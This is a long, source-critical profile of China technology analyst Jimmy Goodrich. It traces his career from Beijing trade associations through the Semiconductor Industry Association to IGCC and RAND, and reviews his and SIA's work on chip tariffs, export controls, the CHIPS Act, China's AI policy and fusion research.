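# Jimmy Goodrich: his career from the Semiconductor Industry Association to the UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation and RAND

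## Education, employers and dates in his official biographies

Jimmy Goodrich is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy with a particular interest in semiconductors. He is a senior fellow at the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a University of California research network on international security, and a consultant to RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. He also advises technology firms and investors, according to his current IGCC biography, *Jimmy Goodrich*.

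Goodrich moved into research after a career in the technology industry. For most of the time since the mid-2000s, he worked for technology companies and their trade associations, first in Beijing and then in Washington. His longest post was at the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents the US chip industry. He was its vice president for global policy while the association campaigned for the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that provided about $52 billion for US chip production and research.

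### The organisations he worked for

The United States Information Technology Office (USITO) is a trade association in Beijing that represents American information technology firms in China. It registered there as a non-profit in 1995 and was partly funded at the start by a US government grant, according to the EastWest Institute's *The American Contribution to China's Cyberpower*. In a one-page introduction, USITO (2015) offered members help with Chinese rules on procurement, information security and technical standards, and a channel to the officials who write them.

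Goodrich later worked for two of USITO's four parent associations in the United States, SIA and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington association for technology companies. Both backed the submission about barriers to the Chinese market that USITO (2014) sent to the US Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative. He therefore moved between three employers that already worked together.

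The South China Morning Post listed Toyota, Nokia and China's Lenovo among the members of Washington-based ITI, and reported that companies use the council partly because they are reluctant to air their differences with the governments that regulate them. SIA's membership is narrower. Five microelectronics pioneers founded the association in 1977, and in 2014 its members accounted for 80 per cent of American chip production. In May 2025, SIA told the Senate Finance Committee that its members accounted for 99 per cent of the US industry by revenue (Isaacs 2025, *Testimony of David Isaacs*). Because the 2014 figure measures production, the two do not show how much SIA grew.

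Goodrich also worked in Beijing for two companies: APCO Worldwide, a public affairs consultancy, and Cisco Systems, which makes networking equipment.

Goodrich's research posts are at IGCC and RAND. IGCC belongs to the University of California, and its steering committee includes faculty members from all ten of the university's campuses and representatives of the Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos national laboratories (Shingler, 2022, *IGCC Welcomes Courtenay Monroe as Chair, Steering Committee*). RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), a profile of its president, describes RAND as a nonprofit, nonpartisan research organisation. Goodrich has also held a post at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

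### One text on many websites

Most of the public information about his early jobs comes from short biographies on the websites of conferences, think tanks and trade groups. Speakers usually supply these themselves, and the hosts post them with little or no editing.

Goodrich testified in April 2016 before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, and the commission printed a biography of him titled *Jimmy Goodrich*. Almost the same text appears in pages of the same title from USITO and from two Washington think tanks, New America and ITIF. The trade magazine Solid State Technology also used it to advertise a conference talk, in *SIA's VP of Global Policy to address China's new role*. The commission added one line, saying that he had not previously testified before it. These five pages count as one source on any question of fact, and that source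 is probably Goodrich or his employer.

Organizations also differ in whether they update old biographies. ITIF still listed him at SIA in 2026, long after he had left. The web address of a U.S. Chamber of Commerce speaker page, *Jimmy Goodrich*, contains the year 2022, but the text gives his later titles at RAND and IGCC, so someone evidently replaced the biography after the event. A reader who used the address to date the text would place his departure from SIA too early. Dated documents that mention him in passing, such as a newsletter or a report of a meeting, are better evidence, and a few exist.

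### Ohio, Beijing and the move to Washington

Goodrich took his bachelor's degree at Ohio University, where he studied comparative politics and East Asia. His official biographies do not give the year. The Org's *Jimmy G*, a profile on a website of organisation charts, lists the degree as political science, East Asian studies and Chinese language, and adds a certificate in advanced Mandarin from the Harbin Institute of Technology in north-eastern China. The certificate is unconfirmed, because the profile looks machine-made and the official biographies do not mention it. The official biographies do describe him as fluent in Mandarin.

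After university he worked in China for about seven years, for USITO, APCO Worldwide and Cisco. At Cisco, his last employer before ITI, he was director for Greater China government affairs. The order of the other two jobs is less certain, and none of the three jobs is dated.

Goodrich moved to Washington in 2012, according to The Conference Board's *Jimmy Goodrich*, a biography from his SIA years, and a nearly identically worded event page from AmCham China, the American chamber of commerce in Beijing. Both give "a total of seven years" in the Chinese technology sector before the move, which puts his start there around 2005, or somewhat earlier if there were gaps.

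The Hertog Foundation, which runs educational programmes, says he spent "nearly a decade" in China's technology sector before 2012, which would mean he started in about 2002 or 2003. Seven years is much more likely. The 2016 text says he lived in China for "more than 7 years", and every later IGCC biography gives seven. The 2016 text also uses the phrase "nearly a decade", but for all his experience of technology policy, in China and after. An editor could easily have misapplied the phrase to his time in China, though this can't be confirmed.

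Goodrich's biographies give two different titles for his job at ITI. The 2016 text calls him director of global policy, while the Conference Board, AmCham China, Hertog and IGCC biographies call him director of China policy. The work was probably the same under either title, since the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission text describes his job as Chinese and Asia-Pacific issues in cyber security, trade, standards and internet governance. "Global policy" also seems to have been the name of a department. A later ITI official, Naomi Wilson, was "director of global policy for China and Greater Asia", which could be shortened to either director of global policy or director of China policy. If Goodrich had a similar title, both short versions would be right, but no document gives his title in full.

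### Vice president at the Semiconductor Industry Association

John Neuffer was ITI's head of global policy in those years. He already led that work in June 2011, when he spoke for the council at a hearing on Chinese industrial policy (Neuffer, *ITI Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, 2011). On 2 December 2014, SIA announced that he would succeed Brian Toohey as president and chief executive in January. The announcement, *John Neuffer Named President & CEO of SIA* (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2014), also identifies him as a former chairman of USITO. Goodrich joined SIA in 2015, but his biographies don't give the month. Neither they nor the announcement connects his move to Neuffer's.

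Goodrich most likely joined SIA as vice president, but the documents don't prove it. He had the title by April 2016, at most sixteen months after joining, and there is no record of him in a lower post there. The lack of a record is weak evidence, because biographies tend to leave out junior titles. The Conference Board wrote that he "joined SIA in 2015 and is vice president for global policy", which fits an appointment at that rank and a quick promotion equally well.

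*USITO 2017 Fall Board Meeting in Beijing* (2017), a participant's report for the trade association CompTIA, is a dated record from these years that does not rely on a supplied biography. USITO's board met in late November 2017, and a delegation of nearly 40 people from technology companies and associations visited the US ambassador and several Chinese ministries. Goodrich, then SIA's vice president for global policy, succeeded Josh Kallmer of ITI as chair for the coming year. He chaired USITO, his former employer, as SIA's representative, the same capacity in which his biographies say he sat on its executive committee.

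### When he left SIA

His biographies give no date for his departure from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). The latest dated document that places him there is a newsletter, *SIA Member Update*, which lists him as one of two contacts for the export controls on advanced chips that the US government announced on 7 October 2022. (Export controls are rules that require a licence for certain sales abroad, or forbid them.) The newsletter mentions a letter of 11 October and an upcoming briefing on 13 October, so SIA must have written it between about those dates.

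The later limit of the gap comes from his CSIS profile, which calls him James Goodrich. Its list of press appearances starts with an article in *The Wall Street Journal* on 12 February 2024, and CSIS published a commentary under his name on 21 February. He therefore appears to have left SIA between mid-October 2022 and mid-February 2024, a window of sixteen months. The later limit is less certain than the earlier one, because a person can hold an outside post at a think tank alongside another job. The Org would narrow the window a little, as it dates the CSIS post to January 2024 and treats his RAND and IGCC roles as current before then. But its dates may be unreliable, because it describes the CSIS post as a future one in the text and a present one in the heading.

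According to his recent biographies, Goodrich was vice president at SIA for "nearly a decade". Documents show him in the post from April 2016 to October 2022, or six and a half years. The known dates allow at most about nine years, if he joined as vice president in January 2015 and stayed until February 2024. The phrase is fair if he served close to that long, and a generous rounding otherwise. The same biographies give him "two decades" in technology and trade associations, which is roughly seventeen to nineteen years counting from 2005.

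### Titles at IGCC, RAND and CSIS

After SIA, Goodrich held several part-time or outside posts at once, and their titles changed. An early version of IGCC's *Jimmy Goodrich* page lists him as a nonresident fellow at the institute and senior adviser for technology analysis at RAND. "Nonresident" at a think tank usually means that someone contributes work without being on the regular staff. *Jimmy Goodrich*, a biography from UC San Diego's 21st Century China Center, gives both titles and adds a third, senior associate at CSIS. According to The Org, the CSIS post was also nonresident and was at the think tank's Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies. His current IGCC biography omits the CSIS post, and there is no public end date for it.

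Goodrich held his RAND title by 2 December 2024, when Elizabeth Economy of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, recorded an interview with him and introduced him as senior adviser for technology analysis to RAND.

By October 2025 he was a senior fellow at IGCC. A later version of the institute's page, also called *Jimmy Goodrich*, lists that title and now describes him as a consultant to RAND. His 2026 speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Jimmy Goodrich*, lists the same two roles. Only CSIS combines the new IGCC title with the old RAND one. That could mean that the IGCC title changed first, but it could as easily mean that CSIS updated only one of the two titles.

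It is hard to tell whether his work for RAND changed when he became a "consultant". Some of his earlier biographies called him an adviser *at* RAND and others an adviser *to* RAND, and the second phrase would normally describe an outsider. He may have been a contractor throughout, and "consultant" may just be a plainer word for the same arrangement. However, his listed contact address changed from RAND on the early IGCC page to the University of California San Diego on the later ones, which fits a shift in his main affiliation towards the university.

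The description of his SIA work changed over the same period, after he had left the association. In the early IGCC version, his work there "included" research on Chinese industrial policy, meaning the Chinese government's use of money and targets to build up chosen industries. In the later version he "oversaw" that research, and in the current one he was "directing" it. The description of his role in the CHIPS funding also became stronger. In the early version he worked on "efforts to successfully secure" the $52 billion, in the later one he played a key role in those efforts, and in the current one he played a key role in securing the funds. These wordings don't contradict each other, and the current one may well be accurate. But a person can direct research without writing it, so it isn't possible to tell from the biographies alone how much of SIA's published work on China was his own.

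## Testimony and policy papers for the chip industry

On 27 April 2016, Goodrich testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission about China's plans for its chip industry. He said he was there on behalf of the semiconductor industry, and he mostly used "we" rather than "I". The commission's hearing transcript, *China's 13th Five-Year Plan* (2016), therefore records SIA's position.

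### The 2016 testimony

Goodrich wrote that China accounted for nearly 27 per cent of world demand for finished chips and that American firms could not stay competitive without access to its market. He also expected those firms to profit from China's new five-year plan, because the 5G networks and cloud computing it promoted would need chips.

The plan was also a threat, because China wanted to lead every major segment of the industry by 2030, from design to manufacturing equipment. Earlier five-year plans had similar ambitions, but Goodrich took this one more seriously because of the organisation and money behind it. China had published a national chip strategy in 2014 and set up a task force under Vice Premier Ma Kai. The National IC Fund, a state-backed investment fund for chips, had $21 billion, and more than eleven local funds had another $25 billion. The national fund had already spent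 $7 billion on shares in Chinese chip firms. Since 2014, Chinese companies had proposed or completed more than 30 takeovers in the industry, worth nearly $20 billion.

Goodrich warned that Beijing might steer state-owned companies towards Chinese chips, or make foreign firms hand over intellectual property in return for access to the market. He also worried about overcapacity. In industries such as solar panels and LED lighting, he said, state-backed Chinese factories had grown from almost nothing to about 25 per cent of world capacity, while average operating margins fell from about 25 per cent to 5 per cent. He gave these round numbers from memory. SIA feared a similar glut in chips because chip companies pay for research out of their profits, so a long one would damage even the technical leaders.

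Goodrich proposed drawing China further into the global supply chain. He wrote that no chip firm had ever thrived outside it, so China would do better with open markets, intellectual property protection and research spending than with a self-contained industry. He wanted Washington to make this case to Beijing together with Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Europe. When Commissioner Michael Wessel asked what more the United States could do to protect its own industry, Goodrich proposed no new restrictions and pointed to the benefits of zero tariffs and of letting companies decide how to enter the Chinese market.

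The commission's chairman, Dennis Shea, noticed that Goodrich's written statement was cautious. Goodrich had attributed criticism of China to unnamed "industry experts" and written only that Chinese policies "may" depart from market principles. Shea asked Goodrich whether he was holding back. Goodrich replied that SIA took "a little bit of a middle ground" because the Chinese programme was so new. Chinese firms still had only 3 per cent of the world market and could supply only 9 per cent of China's own demand.

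That was a fair reason for caution, but probably not the only one, since SIA's members were also selling to China. Their chief executives may have been more worried in private. Bruce Andrews, then deputy commerce secretary, spoke to them at SIA in November 2015. About a decade later, in ChinaTalk's *Chips Act Lore + a Department of Competitiveness*, he recalled seeing something like fear in their eyes about the Chinese programme. His memory isn't perfect, as he also put the Chinese fund at $250 billion, roughly twelve times Goodrich's figure.

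### Why SIA opposed tariffs on chips

In 2017 the US Trade Representative began investigating China's technology and intellectual property practices under Section 301 of the Trade Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) supported the complaint. Its *Written Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2017) described how Chinese policies pushed American firms to transfer technology. Several sentences are almost identical to ones in Goodrich's testimony, including a passage on China's exports of nearly $600 billion in electronics. He may have drafted them, or a colleague may have copied them from SIA's standard text.

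The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) objected when the government chose tariffs as its response. The first list of goods left out most integrated circuits but included transistors, testing instruments and factory tools. In *Proposed Determination of Action Pursuant to Section 301* (May 2018), SIA asked the government to remove 28 product lines.

A second list proposed tariffs on chips more broadly, and SIA explained its objection most fully in another submission in July, *Proposed Determination of Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2018). Many American firms make chips in the United States, send them to China for assembly, testing and packaging, and then import them. The work in China adds only about 10 per cent of a chip's value. American companies would therefore pay a 25 per cent tariff to import what were largely their own products. Chinese-owned firms exported almost no chips to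 the United States, so the tariff would hardly affect them and would put no pressure on Beijing. SIA calculated that the proposed tariffs would affect $6.3 billion of imports, including manufacturing equipment and other related products.

SIA also told the government that nearly 60 per cent of chip imports from China were American companies' shipments to themselves. This overstates the evidence, because the figure comes from census data on trade between related companies, which, as SIA noted in a footnote, includes foreign companies shipping to their American subsidiaries. However, SIA thought the share looked too low because the same customs category included solar cells. The general point holds either way, since Chinese-owned firms had only about 5 per cent of the world chip market.

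The tariffs went ahead. SIA objected to a further round in September 2018, which covered raw materials, circuit boards and computers, in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Proposed Modification of Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2018). Three years later, during the global chip shortage, it asked the Biden administration for relief. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Index of Comments on the Possible Reinstatement of Previously Extended Exclusions* (2021), imports of chips and related products from China had changed as follows:

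| Year | Imports from China |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.50 billion |
| 2018 | $2.28 billion |
| 2019 | $1.54 billion |
| 2020 | $1.49 billion |

SIA called this a fall of roughly one-third, which is correct when measured from 2018. Measured from 2017, the last year before the tariffs, the fall is 40 per cent. Elsewhere in the same filing, SIA gave the 2020 figure as $2.65 billion, apparently for the same kind of goods, and did not explain the difference.

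The decline also supports SIA's case less than the association suggested. It fits the claim that tariffs disrupted supply, but it also suggests that many buyers found other sources within two years, although SIA had warned that moving production out of China would be slow and expensive. SIA's argument that the tariffs gave Washington little leverage was stronger, because foreign companies still made most of the chips that America imported from China.

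Neither the May 2018 filing nor the December 2021 filing lists an individual author. According to his biographies, Goodrich led SIA's work on trade and China, so he very likely contributed to both, but they present the association's arguments.

### The 2021 white paper on China's chip industry

On 13 July 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) published *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry*, a longer assessment of Chinese policy, again without a named author. SIA estimated that the Chinese government was investing well over $150 billion in chips from 2014 through 2030.

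That total is hard to reproduce. SIA counted $73 billion in the national and local funds, more than $50 billion in grants, equity investments and cheap loans, and a tax exemption that could be worth over $20 billion, which add up to about $143 billion. But SIA also put the two rounds of the national fund at $21 billion and more than $35 billion, and the local funds at $25 billion, which makes at least $81 billion rather than $73 billion. With the higher figure, the total just passes $150 billion.

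The local funds are the weakest part of the estimate. Goodrich also put them at $25 billion in 2016, but in 2017 SIA told the Trade Representative that they had raised more than $80 billion. The estimate is therefore useful for little more than the rough scale of Chinese support. It also mixes subsidies with equity investments, on which the state might earn a return.

SIA thought the results were more modest than the headline number suggested. Chinese firms had 7.6 per cent of world chip sales, and nearly 95 per cent of their manufacturing capacity used older technology. They had announced more than 110 factory projects since 2014, of which 40 were operating and 14 had stopped. SIA expected China to compete well in memory chips and older processors but to remain behind in the most advanced ones for some time.

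The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) was more alarmed, and presented Chinese policy as an attack on innovation in the whole industry. Its *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021) pointed out that China's share of world manufacturing capacity had doubled between 2015 and 2019.

SIA was blunter about policy than Goodrich had been in 2016, and now criticised Chinese subsidies and forced technology transfer in its own name. But it still rejected a general separation of the US and Chinese economies, citing a study which found that this could cost American chip firms 8 to 18 per cent of the world market and up to 124,000 US jobs. Its requests to Washington had changed more. In 2016 Goodrich had wanted the government to persuade China to follow market rules. By 2021 SIA also wanted the United States to subsidise chips itself, and it ended the white paper by urging the House of Representatives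 to approve $52 billion.

### Export controls from 2019 to 2022

SIA accepted some export controls on national security grounds but wanted them to be narrow. It argued mainly that sales of ordinary commercial chips to China paid for research in the United States.

The first big test came in 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. SIA's president, John Neuffer, soon said in a statement that the rules still allowed some sales. In August he asked the department to speed up licences for products that raised no security concerns, especially where foreign competitors could easily replace the American supplier (Semiconductor Industry Association, *SIA Statement Following Commerce’s Announcement to Extend the Temporary General License*, 2019).

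The government tightened the Huawei rules twice in 2020. In SIA's response to the first change, Neuffer described it as less damaging than the broader plans officials had considered. When the government went further in August, he said in the *SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* that he was "surprised and concerned" that the government had dropped its support for a narrow approach. SEMI, the trade association for the wider chip supply chain, warned that the August rules would harm national security by weakening the American industry (SEMI, 2020).

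Much broader controls followed on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips for supercomputers, including some made in other countries with American technology, and limited the work that US citizens could do for Chinese chip factories. In its mild first response, *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), SIA accepted the security goal and asked the government to apply the rules in a targeted way, together with other countries.

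Goodrich was more critical at an online panel on 4 November, according to *Semiconductor Export Restrictions Could Harm U.S. Companies, Industry Says* (McGarry, 2022). He complained that the United States had acted without its allies. Until they adopted similar rules, he said, the controls would encourage "the de-Americanization" of intellectual property and supply chains. He said a multinational company would do its development in Singapore, Malaysia, India or Australia to escape the American rules. He also said some firms expected to lose between $1 billion and $2.5 billion in revenue.

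These are Goodrich's own words, but he was speaking as an SIA vice president, and the argument matches the white paper's call for controls that were "multilateral, narrow, and targeted". It is therefore unclear from them whether he personally opposed the new rules. The article places him at SIA about three weeks after the October newsletter, so he cannot have left before November 2022.

American officials who supported tighter controls wanted to stop China from using advanced chips in weapons and military computing, and from learning to make such chips itself. They considered lost sales acceptable if the controls worked. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had looked for parts of the supply chain where controls could be effective. CSET (2021) noted that the United States and its allies led the industry while China lagged, and that the US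 industry alone contributed 39 per cent of the supply chain's value.

The two sides were partly arguing about different products. SIA's case is strongest for ordinary chips that foreign rivals can also sell, because a ban costs American firms money and hurts China little. It is much weaker for advanced chips and machines with no good substitute. Goodrich's point about allies matters in both cases, since a control fails if another country supplies the same product. That is a reason to get allies to join, but it does not show that the United States should have waited for them.

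### The campaign for the CHIPS and Science Act

The law began as a bill that two senators and two representatives introduced in June 2020. Congress soon passed a version without funding, according to the American Institute of Physics. The fight over the next two years was mostly about funding.

The same month, SIA made its case for factory subsidies in *Strengthening the US Semiconductor Industrial Base* (2020). In September it published a more detailed study with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020), this time with Goodrich as a named author. The study found that the American share of world chip manufacturing had fallen from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent. Over ten years, a new factory in the United States cost about 30 per cent more to build and run than one in Taiwan,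 South Korea or Singapore, and 50 per cent more than one in China. BCG and SIA attributed between 40 and 70 per cent of the gap to government incentives, and recommended a federal programme of $20 billion to $50 billion.

Goodrich also co-authored a second BCG study with Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues in April 2021, after a chip shortage had made the subject urgent. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* examined how the industry had come to depend on a supply chain spread around the world.

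SIA also organised the industry's customers through the Semiconductors in America Coalition, which its members formed with companies including Apple, Amazon Web Services and AT&T, Semiconductor Digest reported. In 2021 SIA and 19 other groups wrote to Congress to ask for the money and a tax credit. SIA then publicised a letter from 59 senior executives, and in 2022 it backed another from 123. Major chip manufacturers lobbied separately, spending $19.6 million in the first half of 2022, according to figures that Stein cited in the Guardian.

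SIA's job forecasts now look too high. Its *Summary of Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing Report* (2020) predicted that incentives could bring up to 19 new factories and 70,000 jobs. In May 2021, SIA and Oxford Economics forecast 42,000 new jobs in the chip industry itself. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) estimate that the law has directly created 15,000 to 16,000. They don't treat this as a failure, because chip factories rely far more on machinery than on workers and many supporters cared more about security and supply chains than jobs.

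### Did Goodrich play a key role?

Independent accounts of how the law passed indicate that SIA played a large role, but they don't show whether Goodrich played the "key role" claimed in his current IGCC biography.

Most of these accounts focus on politicians. The Associated Press' *Bumps, bipartisanship in long fight for semiconductor bill* (2022) drew on interviews with 11 officials and described the work of the White House, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Senator John Cornyn. In Statecraft's *How to Pass the CHIPS and Science Act*, Gerry Petrella, then Senator Chuck Schumer's policy director, explained the negotiations in Congress. Neither account mentions SIA or Goodrich. This is only weak evidence against his influence on the bill, because officials tend to recall the work of other officials, and Raimondo counted 250 meetings with businesses and outside groups.

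The origins of the law are also disputed. Andrews, who later ran government affairs at Intel, told ChinaTalk that it began when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo tried to bring the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to Arizona and TSMC asked for help with the extra cost. Senator Cornyn's office also credits Pompeo, along with Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross. But Andrews praised SIA for giving lawmakers good data when he thought hardly anyone in Congress understood the industry. Goodrich did this kind of work with BCG.

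SIA gets the most credit for the law from one of its critics. *Where the Chips Fell*, an August 2022 opinion piece in the policy journal American Affairs, called the law "in many ways the brainchild" of the association. According to the article, SIA pushed for a smaller bill limited to chips, then fought restrictions on how companies could use the subsidies. The final law let the commerce secretary exempt recipients from limits on investing in Chinese factories, which the article said undermined the bill's purpose. The article gives no sources for most of its claims about lobbying, but a critic had no reason to flatter SIA. It doesn't name Goodrich either.

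Lobbying Congress also seems to have been mainly the job of a colleague, David Isaacs. He signed SIA's October 2021 lobbying disclosure to the U.S. Senate (2021), which covered the chip bill. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) lists him as SIA's vice president of government affairs.

The 2020 study is the best evidence of Goodrich's role in the funding. He and his co-authors recommended up to $50 billion before Congress had set any amount, and Congress later approved about $52 billion. They may well have influenced that number, though none of these accounts traces it to them. The documents support the milder claim in his early biographies that he worked on the effort to secure the money. He may also have played a key role, but so far the only source for that is his own biography.

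## Research on Chinese technology for RAND and the University of California

After leaving SIA, Goodrich began to publish research under his own name. IGCC labels the views in his blog articles as his own, so the articles are better evidence of what he thinks than anything he wrote for the chip industry. His RAND paper on AI is less clear evidence of his own views because he was one of five authors.

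### China's industrial policy for AI

On 26 June 2025, RAND published *Full Stack*, a paper by Kyle Chan, Gregory Smith, Goodrich, Gerard DiPippo and Konstantin Pilz on what Beijing was doing to support its AI industry and whether it would work (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025). Chan described himself as the lead author in *China's AI industrial policy*, a newsletter post announcing the paper, but did not say who wrote which part (Chan, 2025). Given his background, Goodrich may have worked on the chip material, but this is a guess.

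The "stack" in the title means the layers of technology that an AI product depends on. Chips are at the bottom, followed by the data centres that house them, the AI models, and the applications that people and companies use.

China is developing its own alternatives at every layer, mainly to protect itself from US sanctions. It has had the most trouble with chips. US-led export controls cover both AI chips and the machines that make them, and Chan and colleagues thought China would struggle to overcome these controls even with massive state support. Chinese companies are short of computing power, so they have to choose between better models now and less exposure to sanctions later. The government makes the shortage worse by allocating AI chips to companies inefficiently.

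In November 2022, while still at SIA, Goodrich warned that the new export controls would encourage companies to remove American technology from their supply chains. The RAND paper partly supports this warning, at least for China. But according to the paper, the controls also had a real effect on Chinese AI, as their supporters wanted.

The main data-centre project is a national network that pools computing power from different regions. China's planning agency launched it in 2021, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. It is linked to a plan to move more data processing to the west of the country, where land and electricity are cheaper. Chan reported that some of the data centres were poorly built and that China still had far less computing power than the United States. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer noted that the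 new plan continues the network, which she saw as an attempt to get more out of the hardware China already has.

The state supports AI models partly through laboratories that local governments set up, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which do basic research, train specialists and help write industry standards. Officials and companies also favour open-source models, because free models attract developers who might otherwise build on American ones. In applications, the government is most interested in robotics and industrial automation.

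Chan and colleagues attributed most of the industry's growth to private companies rather than the state. But they expected government support to help, and predicted that China would remain "at least a close second" to the United States.

### Is Beijing racing to build AGI?

The paper's most disputed finding concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Chan wrote that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, are trying to build it, but that policymakers are focused on a resilient industry that raises productivity in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, rather than on winning a race to AGI. State support fits this reading, since a government that wanted AGI above all would presumably concentrate its scarce chips in a few leading laboratories and put less emphasis on factory robots.

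Three months later, Johnson (2025) disagreed in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. He argued that the Communist Party treats advanced research and wide use of AI as two parts of one strategy, so evidence that it promotes wide use does not count against its pursuit of advanced research. His best evidence comes from local governments. The city of Beijing backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it published measures that called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025.

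Johnson's evidence about the national leadership is weaker. He conceded that Xi Jinping's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term AGI, but argued that it presupposed the ambition to build it. He also cited an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 that called for "general large models" alongside models for particular industries. "General" here most naturally means that a model is not limited to one industry, which is true of any ordinary chatbot. Johnson did show that AGI has official support in China, and the RAND finding would be wrong if it meant that the state had no interest in AGI. But as a claim about the central government's priorities, the finding is better supported than Johnson's.

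The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a major AI plan in August 2025, after the RAND paper came out. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) still held that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal. Goodrich did not sign that testimony, so it isn't evidence that he still agrees. He is also not an author of RAND's next large study of the subject, *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026).

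### Fusion energy and ocean science

At IGCC, Goodrich has written about sciences that get less attention in Washington than chips or AI. In a May 2025 blog article, *Fusion and China’s Quest for Energy Independence*, he described how China organises its work on nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, whereas today's nuclear plants split heavy ones.

Most of China's known fusion work uses tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold very hot gas in place with magnets. State institutes run the main ones, including EAST, which set a world record in 2025 by keeping its gas at over 100 million degrees Celsius for more than 1,000 seconds. In a 2024 report, the Chinese Academy of Engineering set a goal of commercial fusion power by 2040. A few private firms also work on fusion, often with government money.

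Goodrich thought American private companies were still ahead in innovation, but he expected China to have the advantage in a long race because it could fund large fusion machines for many years without annual budget fights. He wanted the United States to adopt a federally funded national fusion strategy. His argument resembles SIA's case for the CHIPS and Science Act, although he was now speaking for himself.

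*Oceans of Ambition* (Goodrich, 2025), published in November, is more descriptive and recommends no policy. Goodrich drew on five-year plans, leaders' speeches and grant guidelines. He listed more than 20 new ocean research centres, a growing fleet of research ships and submersibles, and a laboratory 2,000 metres down on the floor of the South China Sea. The laboratory should open by 2030, and six people will be able to live there for up to 30 days. He also noted that sensors for ocean research can track submarines.

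Not all of his figures support the idea that China is overtaking the United States. China made 246 deep-sea dives in the previous year, more than all other countries combined, but its deepest crewed dive, 10,909 metres in 2020, was slightly shallower than one by an American submersible in 2019. China has a robot that can reach the deepest trenches, and the United States has had none since 2014. However, American institutes have chosen to work on vehicles for 6,000 metres, and Goodrich pointed out that 98 per cent of the ocean floor is within that range.

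A table heading in the article dates the new centres to "since 2025". This may be a misprint, as it would mean more than 20 new centres in about ten months. Goodrich also described a research programme as still active after writing that the government had merged it into a larger one in 2016.

### The brief on pulsed power fusion

*China's Hidden Quest to Win in Pulsed Power Fusion* (2026) is Goodrich's longest work for IGCC. He thanked Jackson Martin, an independent China researcher, for contributing to the research and writing.

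Pulsed power is an alternative to the tokamak. A bank of capacitors releases its stored electricity all at once through a small metal cylinder containing fusion fuel. The current creates a magnetic field that crushes the cylinder in less than a millionth of a second, making the fuel so hot and dense that some of its atoms fuse. Physicists call this a Z-pinch. It is a form of inertial confinement fusion, which also includes firing powerful lasers at a fuel pellet.

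The Z machine at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico is the most powerful pulsed power machine in the world. According to Goodrich, it produces 30 million amperes, and China's best, Julong-1, produces about 10 million. China plans to build Julong-2, which would produce 50 million. It would test ideas for a hybrid power plant in which a Z-pinch sends neutrons into a layer of uranium. This would multiply the energy and turn some of the uranium into plutonium.

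Goodrich identified four main institutions:

- the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) in Sichuan, which designs China's nuclear weapons
- the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which studies the effects of nuclear explosions
- Xi'an Jiaotong University
- Tsinghua University in Beijing

He found them largely by tracing projects and people through public documents. In 2020, Sichuan's government asked for a 50-million-ampere machine to be included in the next national plan, and Julong-2 appeared in both the national and provincial plans in 2021. CAEP advertised 2,000 jobs in its inertial fusion programmes. Peng Xianjue, who helped design China's hydrogen bomb, proposed the hybrid reactor in 2008 and now runs two fusion companies, one of which says in its corporate filings that it wants to commercialise the design. This is the most convincing part of the brief because the documents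 come from different offices and agree.

Goodrich was less consistent about who is ahead. He wrote of China's "rapidly expanding lead" in inertial fusion, but elsewhere ranked its pulsed power machines second to those of the American laboratories. China's lead is in construction, where he counted three inertial fusion systems being built and two in late planning, against none in the United States. He also wrote that each of the new Chinese machines would be more powerful than its American equivalent, but one on his own list, at 10 to 20 million amperes, would be weaker than the Z machine.

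In a later report from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Heinrichs, Creedon and Remler shared Goodrich's concern but gave more weight to American strengths. They noted that the United States has the only facility to have achieved fusion ignition, as well as strong laboratories, private capital and leading start-ups. Like Goodrich, they thought the country lacked a national strategy to use them.

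### The $10 billion estimate

Goodrich wrote that Chinese military and civilian institutions had invested "around $10 billion" in new fusion projects of all kinds, but he gave no source or calculation. Two smaller figures in the brief give some idea of what that total includes. One is an estimated $6.5 billion for recent advanced projects, in which tokamaks play a large part, and the other is a projected $2.3 billion for Julong-2 and one other Z-pinch machine. The second figure is also hard to check. A chart in the brief lists 15 billion yuan (roughly $2.1 billion) next to the Xi'an project. If that is the other machine, little would be left for Julong-2, which is much larger.

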